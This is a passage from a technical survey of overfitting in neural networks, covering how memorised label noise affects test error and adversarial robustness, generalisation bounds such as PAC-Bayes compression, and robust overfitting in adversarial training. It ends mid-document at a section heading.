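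Bartlett and colleagues' proofs do not cover deep networks. Even very wide networks that behave like linear models violate the proofs' assumption that each input is a linear transformation of independent components.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

To describe what real networks do, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, divided learning methods by the test error they approach as a noisy training set grows. With $K$ equally common classes, the possibilities are:

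| Overfitting | Test error approaches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible error | Averaging nearby labels, with weights that become infinite at each training example |
| Tempered | A value between the lowest possible error and chance | Copying the label of the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | Chance, $1 - 1/K$ | Some models with just enough parameters to fit the data |

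Mallinar and colleagues trained Wide ResNets to fit CIFAR-10 perfectly, once with all ten classes and once with the classes merged into animals and vehicles. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and adding training images did not remove the damage, so the overfitting was tempered. The curves approached straight lines with a slope of about one, which means each extra percentage point of flipped labels eventually raised test error by about one point. Copying the label of the nearest training image does equally badly, because with enough data it is wrong as often as the training labels are.

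On photographs of the digits 0 and 1 from SVHN, early-stopped networks approached zero test error as the training set grew, even with a sizable share of flipped labels, while networks trained to a perfect fit did not. On a synthetic regression task, a single network's test error was close to the lowest possible early in training, then rose to a higher plateau as the network fitted the noise.

Overfitting is therefore not benign in networks that have fitted many random labels. But when only a few labels are wrong, tempered overfitting is hard to notice. If test error rises by one percentage point for each percentage point of wrong labels, a training set with 0.5% wrong labels would lower test accuracy by about half a point. Continued learning of difficult but correctly labelled images could easily offset that loss.

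Mallinar and colleagues also calculated how much fitting noisy labels perfectly raises the test error of kernel regression, which bases its predictions on a measure of similarity between inputs. If the $i$-th largest variance among the kernel's directions is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, the test error approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and the lowest possible error. The Laplace kernel, which in this respect resembles a very wide ReLU network, has $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$ for $d$-dimensional inputs. Its excess error is therefore $\sigma^2/d$, which is a tenth of the noise variance when inputs have ten dimensions. The calculation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but simulations agree with it.

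### The effect of input dimension in ReLU networks

*From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2023) proves a similar dependence on dimension for networks with one hidden layer. The correct label is always $+1$, and each of $m$ training labels is flipped to $-1$ with probability $p$. The analysis covers networks that fit every training label and are consistent with Lyu and Li's margin results.

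With one-dimensional inputs, overfitting is tempered. When $m$ is large, the error against the true labels is at least proportional to $p^5$ and at most proportional to $\sqrt{p}$. If training also reaches a local optimum of the margin problem, the error is proportional to $p$. When a flipped example sits between two correct ones, the network's output has to cross zero on both sides of it, and the misclassified stretch between the crossings takes up a fixed share of the gap. More data shrinks the gaps but also adds flipped examples, so the error does not vanish.

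Overfitting becomes benign when inputs are high-dimensional. Random inputs are then nearly perpendicular, and fitting each $+1$ example separately would require large weights. A fit with smaller weights uses the bias terms to make the output positive everywhere and fits the few $-1$ examples individually. Kornowski and colleagues proved this when $p is small enough$, the network's weights are nearly as small as possible, and the dimension is at least about $m^2$. Without bias terms, a network with two hidden units that fits even one flipped label is wrong on at least half of all inputs.

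In their experiments with 500 and 2,000 examples, overfitting changed gradually from tempered to benign as the dimension increased, and the change happened well below the dimension the theorem requires. When nearly half the labels were wrong, the error stayed well above zero at every dimension they tried. A network with 50 hidden units behaved much like one with 3,000, whereas Wen and colleagues found that wider networks lost less accuracy on CIFAR-10.

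A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, far fewer than the square of the number of training images (50,000² = 2.5 billion). The dataset is therefore far outside the range of the high-dimensional theorem, which is consistent with Mallinar and colleagues' finding of tempered overfitting on CIFAR-10.

### How a small region of errors grows under attack

The effect of an adversary depends on geometry. Suppose each memorised error changes the network's predictions within a distance $r$ of the wrongly labelled example, and an adversary can move any input by up to $\varepsilon$. The adversary succeeds from anywhere within $r + \varepsilon$. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of the affected region grows by a factor of

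$$\left(\frac{r+\varepsilon}{r}\right)^d$$

If $\varepsilon = r$, the radius of each region doubles, so in 10 dimensions its volume grows by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If the original regions contain 0.01% of inputs, the enlarged ones contain about 10%. The memorised mistakes would then add only about 0.01 percentage points to ordinary test error, but about ten to robust error. In one dimension, the same attack would raise the share of inputs in these regions only from 0.01% to 0.02%.

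This toy model assumes that inputs are spread uniformly and that the regions are round and don't overlap, even after they grow. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it gives a factor above $10^{900}$, which is impossible for a share of inputs. Real images also occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so most of the added volume may contain no images.

### Label noise and robust error in trained networks

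Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2021), in *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?*, looked for the effect in networks trained in the standard way. They randomly changed some training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained until the networks fitted nearly all the training data. As they changed more labels, robust error rose much faster than ordinary test error.

Memorising wrong labels provably harms robustness if the data form tight enough clusters. Suppose all inputs lie in 100 equally common clusters, each with a single true class and each narrow enough that an adversary can move any input to any other point in the same cluster. If a classifier fits one wrongly labelled training example, the adversary can make it misclassify every input in that cluster by moving the input onto that example. If 10% of labels are wrong, about 7,600 training examples give a 95% chance that every cluster contains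 at least one wrong label. A classifier that fits all the training labels then has a robust error of 100%, although its ordinary test error could be zero because it could be wrong only at the mislabelled examples themselves.

Real images don't obviously form such clusters. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, dropped the assumption and proved a bound for any data confined to a bounded region. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover the region, and let $\eta$ be the share of wrong labels. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every perfect fit has a robust error of at least 25% at radius $\rho$ once the number of training examples reaches

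$$\frac{8N}{\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

However, $N$ grows exponentially with dimension. For MNIST at a radius of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the bound could require more than $10^{784}$ images, but Sanyal and colleagues had seen the effect with 50,000. No general theorem can close this gap, because fitting wrong labels doesn't have to harm robustness in high dimensions. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, Paleka and Sanyal constructed classifiers that fit $1.01^d$ noisy examples and remain robust almost everywhere, because the examples are so far apart that an adversary can rarely reach one. The harm in trained networks must therefore depend on the data or on how networks fit the labels.

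The CIFAR-10 results of Sanyal and colleagues also let us check the toy model. One network reached 80% robust error at a radius of 0.004 when 10% of the labels were wrong, and at a radius of 0.001 when 70% were wrong. If the affected share of inputs were proportional to the noise rate times the radius to the power $k$, then $4^k$ would have to equal 7, so $k$ would be about 1.4. Paleka and Sanyal consider a dimension below 2 unrealistic for CIFAR-10. (The calculation treats the original regions as tiny compared with the perturbation. Larger regions would allow a higher dimension.)

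Paleka and Sanyal suggest a different shape for the regions where a network gives a memorised wrong answer. A region may be narrow along the directions in which real images vary, because nearby training images there have correct labels, but wide in other directions, where there are no training images. Ordinary test images never fall in the wide part, but an adversary can move many of them into it with a small change. Paleka and Sanyal proved in a two-dimensional example that such a shape can produce high robust error from few wrong labels, and they present the example as an illustration of what networks might do.

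### Large weights behind small average errors

Linear regression shows the conflict between average error and robustness more exactly. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the same minimum-norm fit as Bartlett and colleagues, but let an adversary move each new input by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to $\alpha$. The most damaging move is along the fitted weights $\hat\theta$, in whichever direction increases the existing error. It changes the prediction by $\alpha\|\hat\theta\|$, so the squared error under attack is at least

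$$\alpha^2\|\hat\theta\|^2 + \text{ordinary squared error}$$

In the example with 100,000 weak directions, fitting the noise adds about $10\sigma^2$ to the squared length of the weights. An adversary who can perturb an input by $\alpha = 1$, about a tenth of the length of a typical input, can therefore add about $10\sigma^2$ to the squared error. Without an attack, the same memorised noise adds only about $0.02\sigma^2$, because a random new input is nearly perpendicular to the weights that store the noise. An adversary can choose a perturbation that lines up with those weights.

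In general, the squared length of the noise-fitting weights is at least proportional to $n\sigma^2$ divided by the total variance of the weak directions. Benign overfitting requires this total variance to become negligible compared with $n$. For a fixed level of noise, the squared length and the error under attack therefore grow without limit, while the ordinary error shrinks to zero. Hao and Zhang proved this for noise above a certain level. Without noise, the minimum-norm fit is a projection of the true weights, so it is no longer than they are. The harm therefore comes from fitting the noise, not from having many parameters.

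Penalising the weights (ridge regression) makes them smaller, but it also shrinks the true signal. Hao and Zhang proved that under further conditions, no penalty strength keeps the error under attack bounded while the ordinary error falls as fast as it does without a penalty. They describe this as being unable to make both errors small, but the theorem only compares rates, so it doesn't rule out a penalised fit that is robust and becomes accurate more slowly.

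Hao and Zhang extended the main result to networks with one hidden layer in the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) regime. When a network is extremely wide and starts from suitable random weights, each weight barely moves during training, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The NTK is the measure of similarity that those features define. The proof requires far more input dimensions than training examples, and far more hidden units than the square of the number of input dimensions. CIFAR-10 does not meet the first condition, and the second would require far more than nine million hidden units.

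### Continued training in very wide networks

In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) object that Hao and Zhang's assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the network to a linear model. They analyse standard training of deeper networks in the NTK regime, with a fixed input dimension and a smooth true function. Training uses squared loss and infinitely small steps, and the outputs in the training data contain noise.

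Their result depends on when training stops. With a suitable stopping time, the error under attack shrinks at the best rate that any method can achieve. If training continues to a perfect fit, the error under attack is at least

$$D\log(n r^d)$$

for large $n$, where $r$ is the adversary's radius and $D$ is a constant. The quantity $nr^d$ is roughly the number of training examples within the adversary's reach. As long as it keeps growing, more data makes the fully trained network less robust. The same lower bound already holds at a finite training time, before the fit is perfect.

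Collecting more data can hurt because the adversary gets more noisy examples to choose from. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved that this affects every perfect fit in regression, whatever procedure found it. Compared with the best method, the error under attack has an extra term of at least the order of

$$\int \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i:\,\|X_i - x\|\le r} \xi_i^2\right]dx$$

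where $X_i$ are the training inputs and $\xi_i$ is the noise in their outputs. The adversary moves $x$ to the noisiest training example within reach, where a perfect fit has to reproduce the noise. The largest of 100 noise values tends to exceed the largest of 10, so the damage grows with the training set. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. Without an adversary, some perfect fits still achieve the best possible rate, so no such penalty is inevitable for ordinary error.

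Hou and colleagues found matching curves when they computed the training of infinitely wide networks on two synthetic problems, with one and five input dimensions, and on a medical dataset with ten variables. The error under attack fell and then rose during training. They also trained a finite network with 100,000 hidden units on 10 noisy points. Its output followed the true function smoothly early in training but had sharp spikes at the noisy points by the end. However, the ordinary error in the infinitely wide networks also fell and then rose, so these experiments show that continued training harms robustness but don't show that it leaves average accuracy intact.

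### How far the explanation reaches

Most of the evidence concerns heavy, random label noise, while the usual benchmarks have much less noise or a different kind. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, and ImageNet has many ambiguous labels. But human mistakes seem to do less damage than random flips. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks to fit perfectly a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had got about 9% of the labels wrong. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels, and more robust than networks trained with the same share of random flips. The images that people mislabelled also had higher memorisation scores, which suggests that they were unusual images with few close neighbours in the test set, as Feldman had argued.

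If 9% human labelling error barely changes robustness, the smaller number of mistakes in the original CIFAR-10 labels probably explains little of the adversarial vulnerability of ordinary classifiers. Hou and colleagues also cite work on high-dimensional linear regression in which a perfect fit was vulnerable even without noise, so memorised errors are only one possible cause.

The regression theorems are a poor match for image classification in other ways. Regression error under attack can grow without limit, whereas a classifier's error cannot exceed 100%. The results for fixed dimension also need many training examples within the adversary's reach. Even if images varied along only ten independent coordinates, each ranging from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 would cover about one trillionth of the space, so a test image would rarely have any of 50,000 training images within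 reach.

Fitting noise does not always ruin robustness. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible standard and robust error if the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang reconcile this result with their own theorem by pointing out that it requires low label noise.

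All the harmful cases above involve standard training, so they don't by themselves explain robust overfitting. A network can be vulnerable throughout standard training without its robust error rising late in the run. Papyan and colleagues and Lyu and Li found no sign of a late decline in robustness in their measurements of standard training on the original labels. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, robust error did rise late, under adversarial training on the original labels with no added noise. An explanation based on memorised errors would have to identify what the network memorises in that setting, such as labels that no longer suit the perturbed images.

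## Whether simplicity and generalisation bounds explain the small gap

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a classifier can do on new examples than on its training set. The usual form is

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \text{penalty}$$

and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of $n$ training examples. With no training errors and a penalty of 8 points, the true error is at most 8%, unless the draw was unusually unlucky. A bound of 100% or more is *vacuous*, because every classifier satisfies it. The best-known penalties are vacuous for large networks. Some researchers conclude that deep learning needs a new theory of generalisation, while others think that an old but less familiar kind of bound is enough.

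### Penalties that ignore the labels

*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$ can fit random labels. For two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, it is

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{H}) = \text{average over } s \text{ of } \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{s_1 h(x_1) + \dots + s_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

where $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ is a list of random labels, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For every random labelling, we pick the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ that agrees with it best, and then average the agreement. A class containing a single classifier scores 0, and a class that can fit any labels scores 1. The penalty is about twice this score in a standard version of the bound. Since large networks can fit random labels, Zhang and colleagues expect their score to be close to 1, which makes the bound vacuous. A better proof wouldn't help, because one penalty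 has to cover every network in the class, including those that have memorised random labels and really do have an enormous gap.

A training procedure is *uniformly stable* if replacing one training example can change the loss on any example only slightly, whatever the dataset. Such a procedure has a small gap between training and test error. But the condition must also hold for randomly labelled data, where standard training doesn't meet it. If a CIFAR-10 image has a random label, a network trained on the image predicts that label, while a network trained without it does so about one time in ten. Replacing that example therefore changes the expected error on the image by about 0.9. Uniform stability covers every possible dataset, so the procedure is no more uniformly stable when the labels we actually have are correct.

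Weaker kinds of stability do take the data into account, but Zhang and colleagues note that the weakest is equivalent to bounding the gap itself, and that researchers have struggled to use it. They also discuss an earlier stability bound for stochastic gradient descent that depends on the number of steps and covers only a very few passes through the data, whereas typical image classifiers train for a hundred or more.

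### The dispute over uniform convergence

Theorists responded by considering only the networks that training tends to reach, such as those with small weights. Most of their bounds still relied on *uniform convergence*, which means finding one limit on the gap that holds for every classifier in a set. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one image at a time, until the networks fitted 99% of the images by a wide margin. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 63% and multiply the bounds by at least 4.8. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values when there were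 more images to fit. With larger batches, the bounds scaled better with the amount of data.

Nagarajan and Kolter then built a linear example in which uniform convergence provably fails. Each input has a few signal coordinates that reveal its class and $D$ coordinates of Gaussian noise whose variances sum to 32. One step of gradient descent from zero adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a new input, the signal contributes 4 towards the right answer, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D = 1{,}000n$, this standard deviation is about 1, and the test error is about 0.004%. On a training input, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and adds about 32, for a total of about 36.

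Reversing the noise in every training input while keeping the signal and the label changes the total to $4 - 32 = -28$, so the classifier gets every reversed input wrong. Yet the reversed dataset was as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same datasets for all classifiers, and each classifier has its own bad dataset. The bound must therefore allow for a classifier with almost no test error and 100% error on a plausible training set, a difference of nearly 100 percentage points. This is true even if the bound covers only classifiers that training produces, all of which have tiny test error.

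A trained network behaved the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points, although its test error was low. Its decision boundary was simple on a large scale but bent around individual training points. This resembles the small regions of error around memorised labels, but here all the training labels were correct.

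The argument applies to bounds that limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter say that nearly all existing techniques give bounds of this kind, but they don't rule out success for networks trained with weight decay. Their result is also compatible with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for a class to be learnable. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general without explaining why one algorithm generalises on one distribution.

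Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the method can still do part of the work. They compare the learned predictor $h$ with a similar surrogate $q$ and split the gap. With $R$ for the true error and $\hat R$ for the training error,

$$R(h) - \hat R(h) = [R(h) - R(q)] + [R(q) - \hat R(q)] + [\hat R(q) - \hat R(h)]$$

In minimum-norm linear regression, $q$ is the fit that training would have reached if the outputs had no noise. Uniform convergence controls the middle term, and the other terms need other arguments. Negrea and colleagues also prove that uniform convergence fails for $h$ itself in this problem, so they accept much of the criticism in their reply.

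Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, instead consider only predictors with zero error on the actual training set. That excludes the troublesome case, in which the classifier gets the whole dataset wrong. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they show that every perfect fit with norm at most $B$ has an expected squared error of at most about

$$\frac{B^2\,T}{n}$$

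where $T$ is the total variance of the weak directions. When overfitting is benign, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ can be fitted with $B^2 \approx \sigma^2 n/T$ if the true signal is small. The bound is then about $\sigma^2$, the lowest error possible. So uniform convergence can explain benign overfitting in at least one setting, and low norm is what matters there. The proof depends on Gaussian inputs and a linear model, so it doesn't reach image classifiers.

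### Charging for the length of a description

Another kind of bound gives each classifier its own penalty. Before seeing the data, we fix a *prefix code*, which writes classifiers as strings of bits such that no string is the beginning of another. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that the code describes in $b$ bits then satisfies

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

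This is the *countable-hypothesis bound*. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error of a single classifier chosen in advance is more than $t$ below its true error with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. We allow a classifier with a $b$-bit description a failure probability of $2^{-b}\delta$ and solve for $t$, which gives the square root above. In a prefix code, the numbers $2^{-b}$ add up to at most 1, so the probability that the bound fails for at least one classifier is at most $\delta$. Because the bound holds for all classifiers at once, we can choose one after looking at the data.

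The table shows the penalty for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at $\delta = 0.05$.

| Description of the classifier | Bits | Penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 1,000 | 8 |
| Long | 100,000 | 83 |
| Any that fits typical random labels | At least about 166,000 | At least 107 |
| Every weight of the small Inception network, at 32 bits each | 52.8 million | About 1,900 |

The third row shows why this bound is more promising than Rademacher complexity. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. A classifier that fits them all describes the labels, given the images, so it can't be much shorter. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) proves that fewer than one in $2^{c-1}$ random labellings can be shortened by $c$ bits. The penalty therefore makes the bound vacuous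 for random labels, as it should, but can be small for real ones.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds generalise this idea to a classifier drawn at random from a distribution $Q$, which may depend on the training data. The code becomes a *prior* $P$, a distribution over classifiers fixed in advance. In the version that Lotfi and colleagues present, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}$$

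where the KL divergence measures how far training has moved $Q$ from $P$. If $Q$ always picks the same classifier $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, or $b\ln 2$ when $P(h) = 2^{-b}$. If many nearby networks work equally well, $Q$ can spread over them and the penalty falls, which is one way in which a flat minimum can help.

### Bounds for real image classifiers

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first error bounds better than guessing for networks of practical size, by compressing the networks after training. Its ImageNet bound was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% error for guessing, and the paper calls its bounds "far from tight". It suggests that a bound would be sharp if a network with 10% training error and 30% test error could be compressed to 30 kilobytes. By the formula above, that size would add 26 points to the training error, giving a bound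 of about 36%.

Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further by restricting training itself. They wrote the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw$$

where $\theta_0$ is a random starting point, $P$ is here a fixed random matrix, and $w$ is a short list of adjustable numbers. They then rounded each entry of $w$ to one of a few learned values. For CIFAR-10, 3,500 numbers and seven values gave a description of 1.2 kilobytes and an error bound of 58.2%. The simple formula would charge about 26 points for that length, so much of the bound probably comes from training images that the compressed network gets wrong.

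The following bounds, in per cent, hold with 95% confidence. The last column comes from Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*.

| Dataset | Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed before seeing data | Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the data | Göring and colleagues, unmodified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 16.6 | 12.4 |
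| CIFAR-100 | 94.6 | 44.4 | 44.6 |
| ImageNet | 93.5 | 40.9 | – |

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bounds in the second column explain much less than those in the first, although they are far tighter. For CIFAR-10, they trained a network on 80% of the images, used it as the centre of the prior, and computed the bound on the other 20%. They got the best bound by leaving that network unchanged. The learning had then all happened before the bound applied, so the bound is essentially a validation error with a margin for chance.

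The bounds in the first column are loose, but how they change is informative. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network and a perceptron with 500,000 parameters each. On normal CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. Shuffling the pixels made it less compressible than the perceptron, and shuffling the labels raised both bounds to 100%. The bounds were nearly equal for a ResNet-18 trained with random batches (74.7%) and with full batches (75.3%). Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1%.

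Göring and colleagues avoid compression and certify the network that people would actually use. They train a second network without one fifth of the training images and add up three quantities, each with a margin for chance:

- the error on the held-out images of a *nearest-neighbour* classifier, which copies the most common label among the closest training images in the second network's last hidden layer
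- how often that classifier disagrees with the second network on the held-out images
- how often the second network disagrees with the original one on unlabelled test images

Two classifiers can differ in their errors only where they disagree, so the sum limits the original network's error. But this bound also needs held-out labels. Counting the second network's mistakes on those images would give a tighter bound, since those mistakes can't exceed the first two quantities combined. The longer method is useful mainly for diagnosis. When Göring and colleagues destroyed the grouping of classes in the hidden layer, the network still fitted its training set perfectly but no longer generalised.

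Their best ImageNet bound is 23.1%, for a nearest-neighbour classifier with an error of 20.9%. The classifier uses features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on other images, so the bound doesn't cover how those features were learned.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports bounds on the test error of 30 unmodified ImageNet networks, including a bound of 30% for a vision transformer with a validation error of 20%. Than and Phan divide the input space into regions and compute a penalty from the number of training images in each. This penalty doesn't depend on the network or the labels, so it should be the same for a network trained on random labels. Zhang and colleagues trained Inception V3 on random ImageNet labels and got a training error of 4.8%. Even a penalty of 30 points, the vision transformer's whole bound,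 would put the test error below 35%, but it was 99.9%. Than and Phan state their theorem for every network that depends on the training set, but this result shows that it can't hold for all of them, so their figures don't belong with the other guarantees. They recommend the computable bound for certifying models, not for understanding generalisation.

### Does deep learning need a new theory?

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that it doesn't. The classical advice was to avoid overfitting by ruling out complicated models. Wilson recommends allowing them but preferring simpler ones among those that fit, which he calls a *soft inductive bias*. His main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with the penalty

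$$\sum_j 2^j w_j^2$$

on its coefficients $w_j$. High powers of the input cost far more than low ones, so the polynomial uses them only when the data require it. It gives sensible fits to simple patterns but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a much older method, likewise fits CIFAR-10 with wrong labels perfectly and still classifies new images reasonably well, getting steadily worse as more labels are wrong.

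On this view, Zhang and colleagues' experiments surprised only people who judged a model by everything it could fit. Countable-hypothesis and PAC-Bayes bounds, which are decades old, depend instead on the solution that training finds. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) similarly explains that the gap should be small when a learner's preferences match the data well enough for a highly favoured classifier to fit the training set. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

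Wilson's examples show convincingly that a model can both fit noise and generalise, and that this is not unique to neural networks. His quantitative case for image classifiers is weaker. He cites the 16.6% bound on CIFAR-10 as surprisingly tight, but Lotfi and colleagues obtained it with a prior trained on the data. He also says that recent bounds can improve as models grow, whereas Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their compression bounds favour smaller networks, even though larger ones tend to generalise better. Wilson leaves open why larger networks seem biased towards simpler solutions, and how networks learn such useful features.

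In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object to explaining the small gap by simplicity. They argue that in classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of models, and a theorem connects a simple class to a small gap. The members needn't be simple, since a small class of very complicated classifiers gets the same guarantee. Newer explanations call an individual solution simple because it has a low norm, is smooth or has a short description. These properties depend on how we describe the solution, and a classifier that is short in one code can be long in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the newer explanations use the word "simplicity" where classical theory had a theorem.

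The countable-hypothesis bound looks like such a theorem, and they discuss compression bounds in a footnote. They answer that these bounds are tight only if the classifiers that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. They are right about what remains to be explained, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee. Once someone has found a 1.2-kilobyte classifier in a code fixed beforehand, the bound requires only that training and test images are independent draws from the same source, not that the world is simple.

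The bound does not explain why a short classifier exists or why training would find one. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several answers to the first question. The world may be simple in general, though they find such a sweeping metaphysical assumption hard to believe. People may collect and label data in ways that create simple patterns. Or photographs may have statistical regularities that suit deep networks, in which case the explanation would be specific to images. They cite work suggesting that the bias of ReLU networks towards simplicity is nearly ideal for image classification but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data.

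Lotfi and colleagues made their network compressible by training it in a small random subspace. Ordinary training has no such restriction, and they leave open whether a guarantee for the compressed network can be extended to the original. Their results show that, with the architecture they used, CIFAR-10 has moderately accurate solutions with short descriptions, but not that an ordinary ResNet generalises well because it has found one.

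### What the bounds imply about late training

All these results concern the gap at one point in training, and the gap can widen while test error falls. A bound on the final network's test error limits late-stage overfitting only loosely. If the network's lowest test error was 5% and the bound guarantees at most 12.4% at the end, test error rose by at most 7.4 points after its low. In standard training without added label noise, the late rises were between about 1 and 5 points, too small for such a bound to rule out. A bound that rises during training also doesn't show that test error is rising, because it is only an upper limit.

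Description length suggests why wrong labels matter late in training. Randomly changing 20% of CIFAR-10's labels to other classes adds about 68,000 bits of information. A network that fits all the changed labels must contain that information, which raises its penalty to at least 69 points. Correct labels impose no comparable minimum, because a short rule might produce them all. This agrees with where late-stage overfitting occurs, but not with its size. Wen and colleagues' wider networks lost less accuracy while fitting the same wrong labels, although the minimum description length was the same for every width.

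## Why adversarial training memorises harmfully

Robust overfitting occurs on CIFAR-10 even with the original labels, whereas standard training on the same images shows clear overfitting only after experimenters change many of the labels. According to most explanations, adversarial training makes a network memorise something that standard training can ignore or memorise safely. The explanations differ on what that is, and some have much better experimental support than others.

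### Labels that no longer fit the perturbed images

In adversarial training, a perturbed image keeps the label of the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat this as a hidden source of label noise. Suppose 100 nearly identical pictures of a cat are correctly labelled "cat". An attack makes them slightly dog-like, so that, judging by its pixels, each is now a cat with probability 90% and a dog with probability 10%. If we relabelled the pictures according to these probabilities, about ten would become "dog", but adversarial training keeps all 100 as "cat". Dong, Liu and Shang count this as 10% label noise.

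They prove a lower limit on the noise for an attack that takes one gradient step against the true class probabilities:

$$\text{share of wrong labels} \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M - \text{sampling error}$$

Here $q$ is the average true probability of the given labels on the unperturbed images, and $L$ caps how fast the true probabilities change between nearby images. $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of those probabilities. At small radii the limit grows with $\varepsilon$, and it is higher when the original images are ambiguous. This fits the known facts that robust overfitting gets worse as the radius increases towards 8/255 and that standard training, where the radius is zero, shows little of it.

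The theorem is weaker than it looks. If every original image is unambiguous, $q$ is 1 and the limit is below zero, which makes it uninformative. The proof also requires $\sigma_m$ to be positive, which it is not wherever the probability of the given label is at its peak. People seldom notice a perturbation of 8/255, so it is unclear in what sense it changes the image's true class probabilities. Dong, Liu and Shang answer that an adversarially trained network's predictions approximate the true probabilities, but their proof of this requires many training images very close to one another, and CIFAR-10 has few.

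This noise also differs from random label flips, which assign the wrong class. "Cat" is still the best single label for the perturbed pictures, and its only error is that it gives that class too high a probability.

### Training on images perturbed once

Adversarial training changes the images and keeps changing them as the weights change. To separate these two effects, Dong, Liu and Shang perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using a network that was already robust, and then trained a Wide ResNet on this fixed set in the standard way for 1,000 epochs. The network clearly overfitted when the perturbation radius was large, such as 16/255. It did not overfit on the original 5,000 images, or when they added Gaussian noise instead, even with a radius of 80/255.

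So late-stage overfitting doesn't require an attack that adapts to the network, but perturbing the images is not enough to cause it. These runs are the closest available comparison with standard training because only the images differ.

But the experiment doesn't show that mismatched labels cause the overfitting. Adversarial perturbations, unlike Gaussian noise, add patterns that a robust network associates with other classes. A network trained on the fixed set might overfit because it links dog-like patterns to the label "cat", whatever the true probabilities are. The radius at which the overfitting was clear is also twice the usual one, and the training set is a tenth of the usual size.

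Dong, Liu and Shang also tested how ambiguous images affect robust overfitting under ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. They scored each unperturbed training image by the average probability that ten robust networks gave to its label, and trained only on the highest-scoring images. Robust overfitting weakened as the scores of the selected images rose, as the theorem predicts. But high-scoring images are also easier in other ways, so this test can't separate the effect of ambiguity from that of difficulty.

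### A second descent after 1,000 epochs

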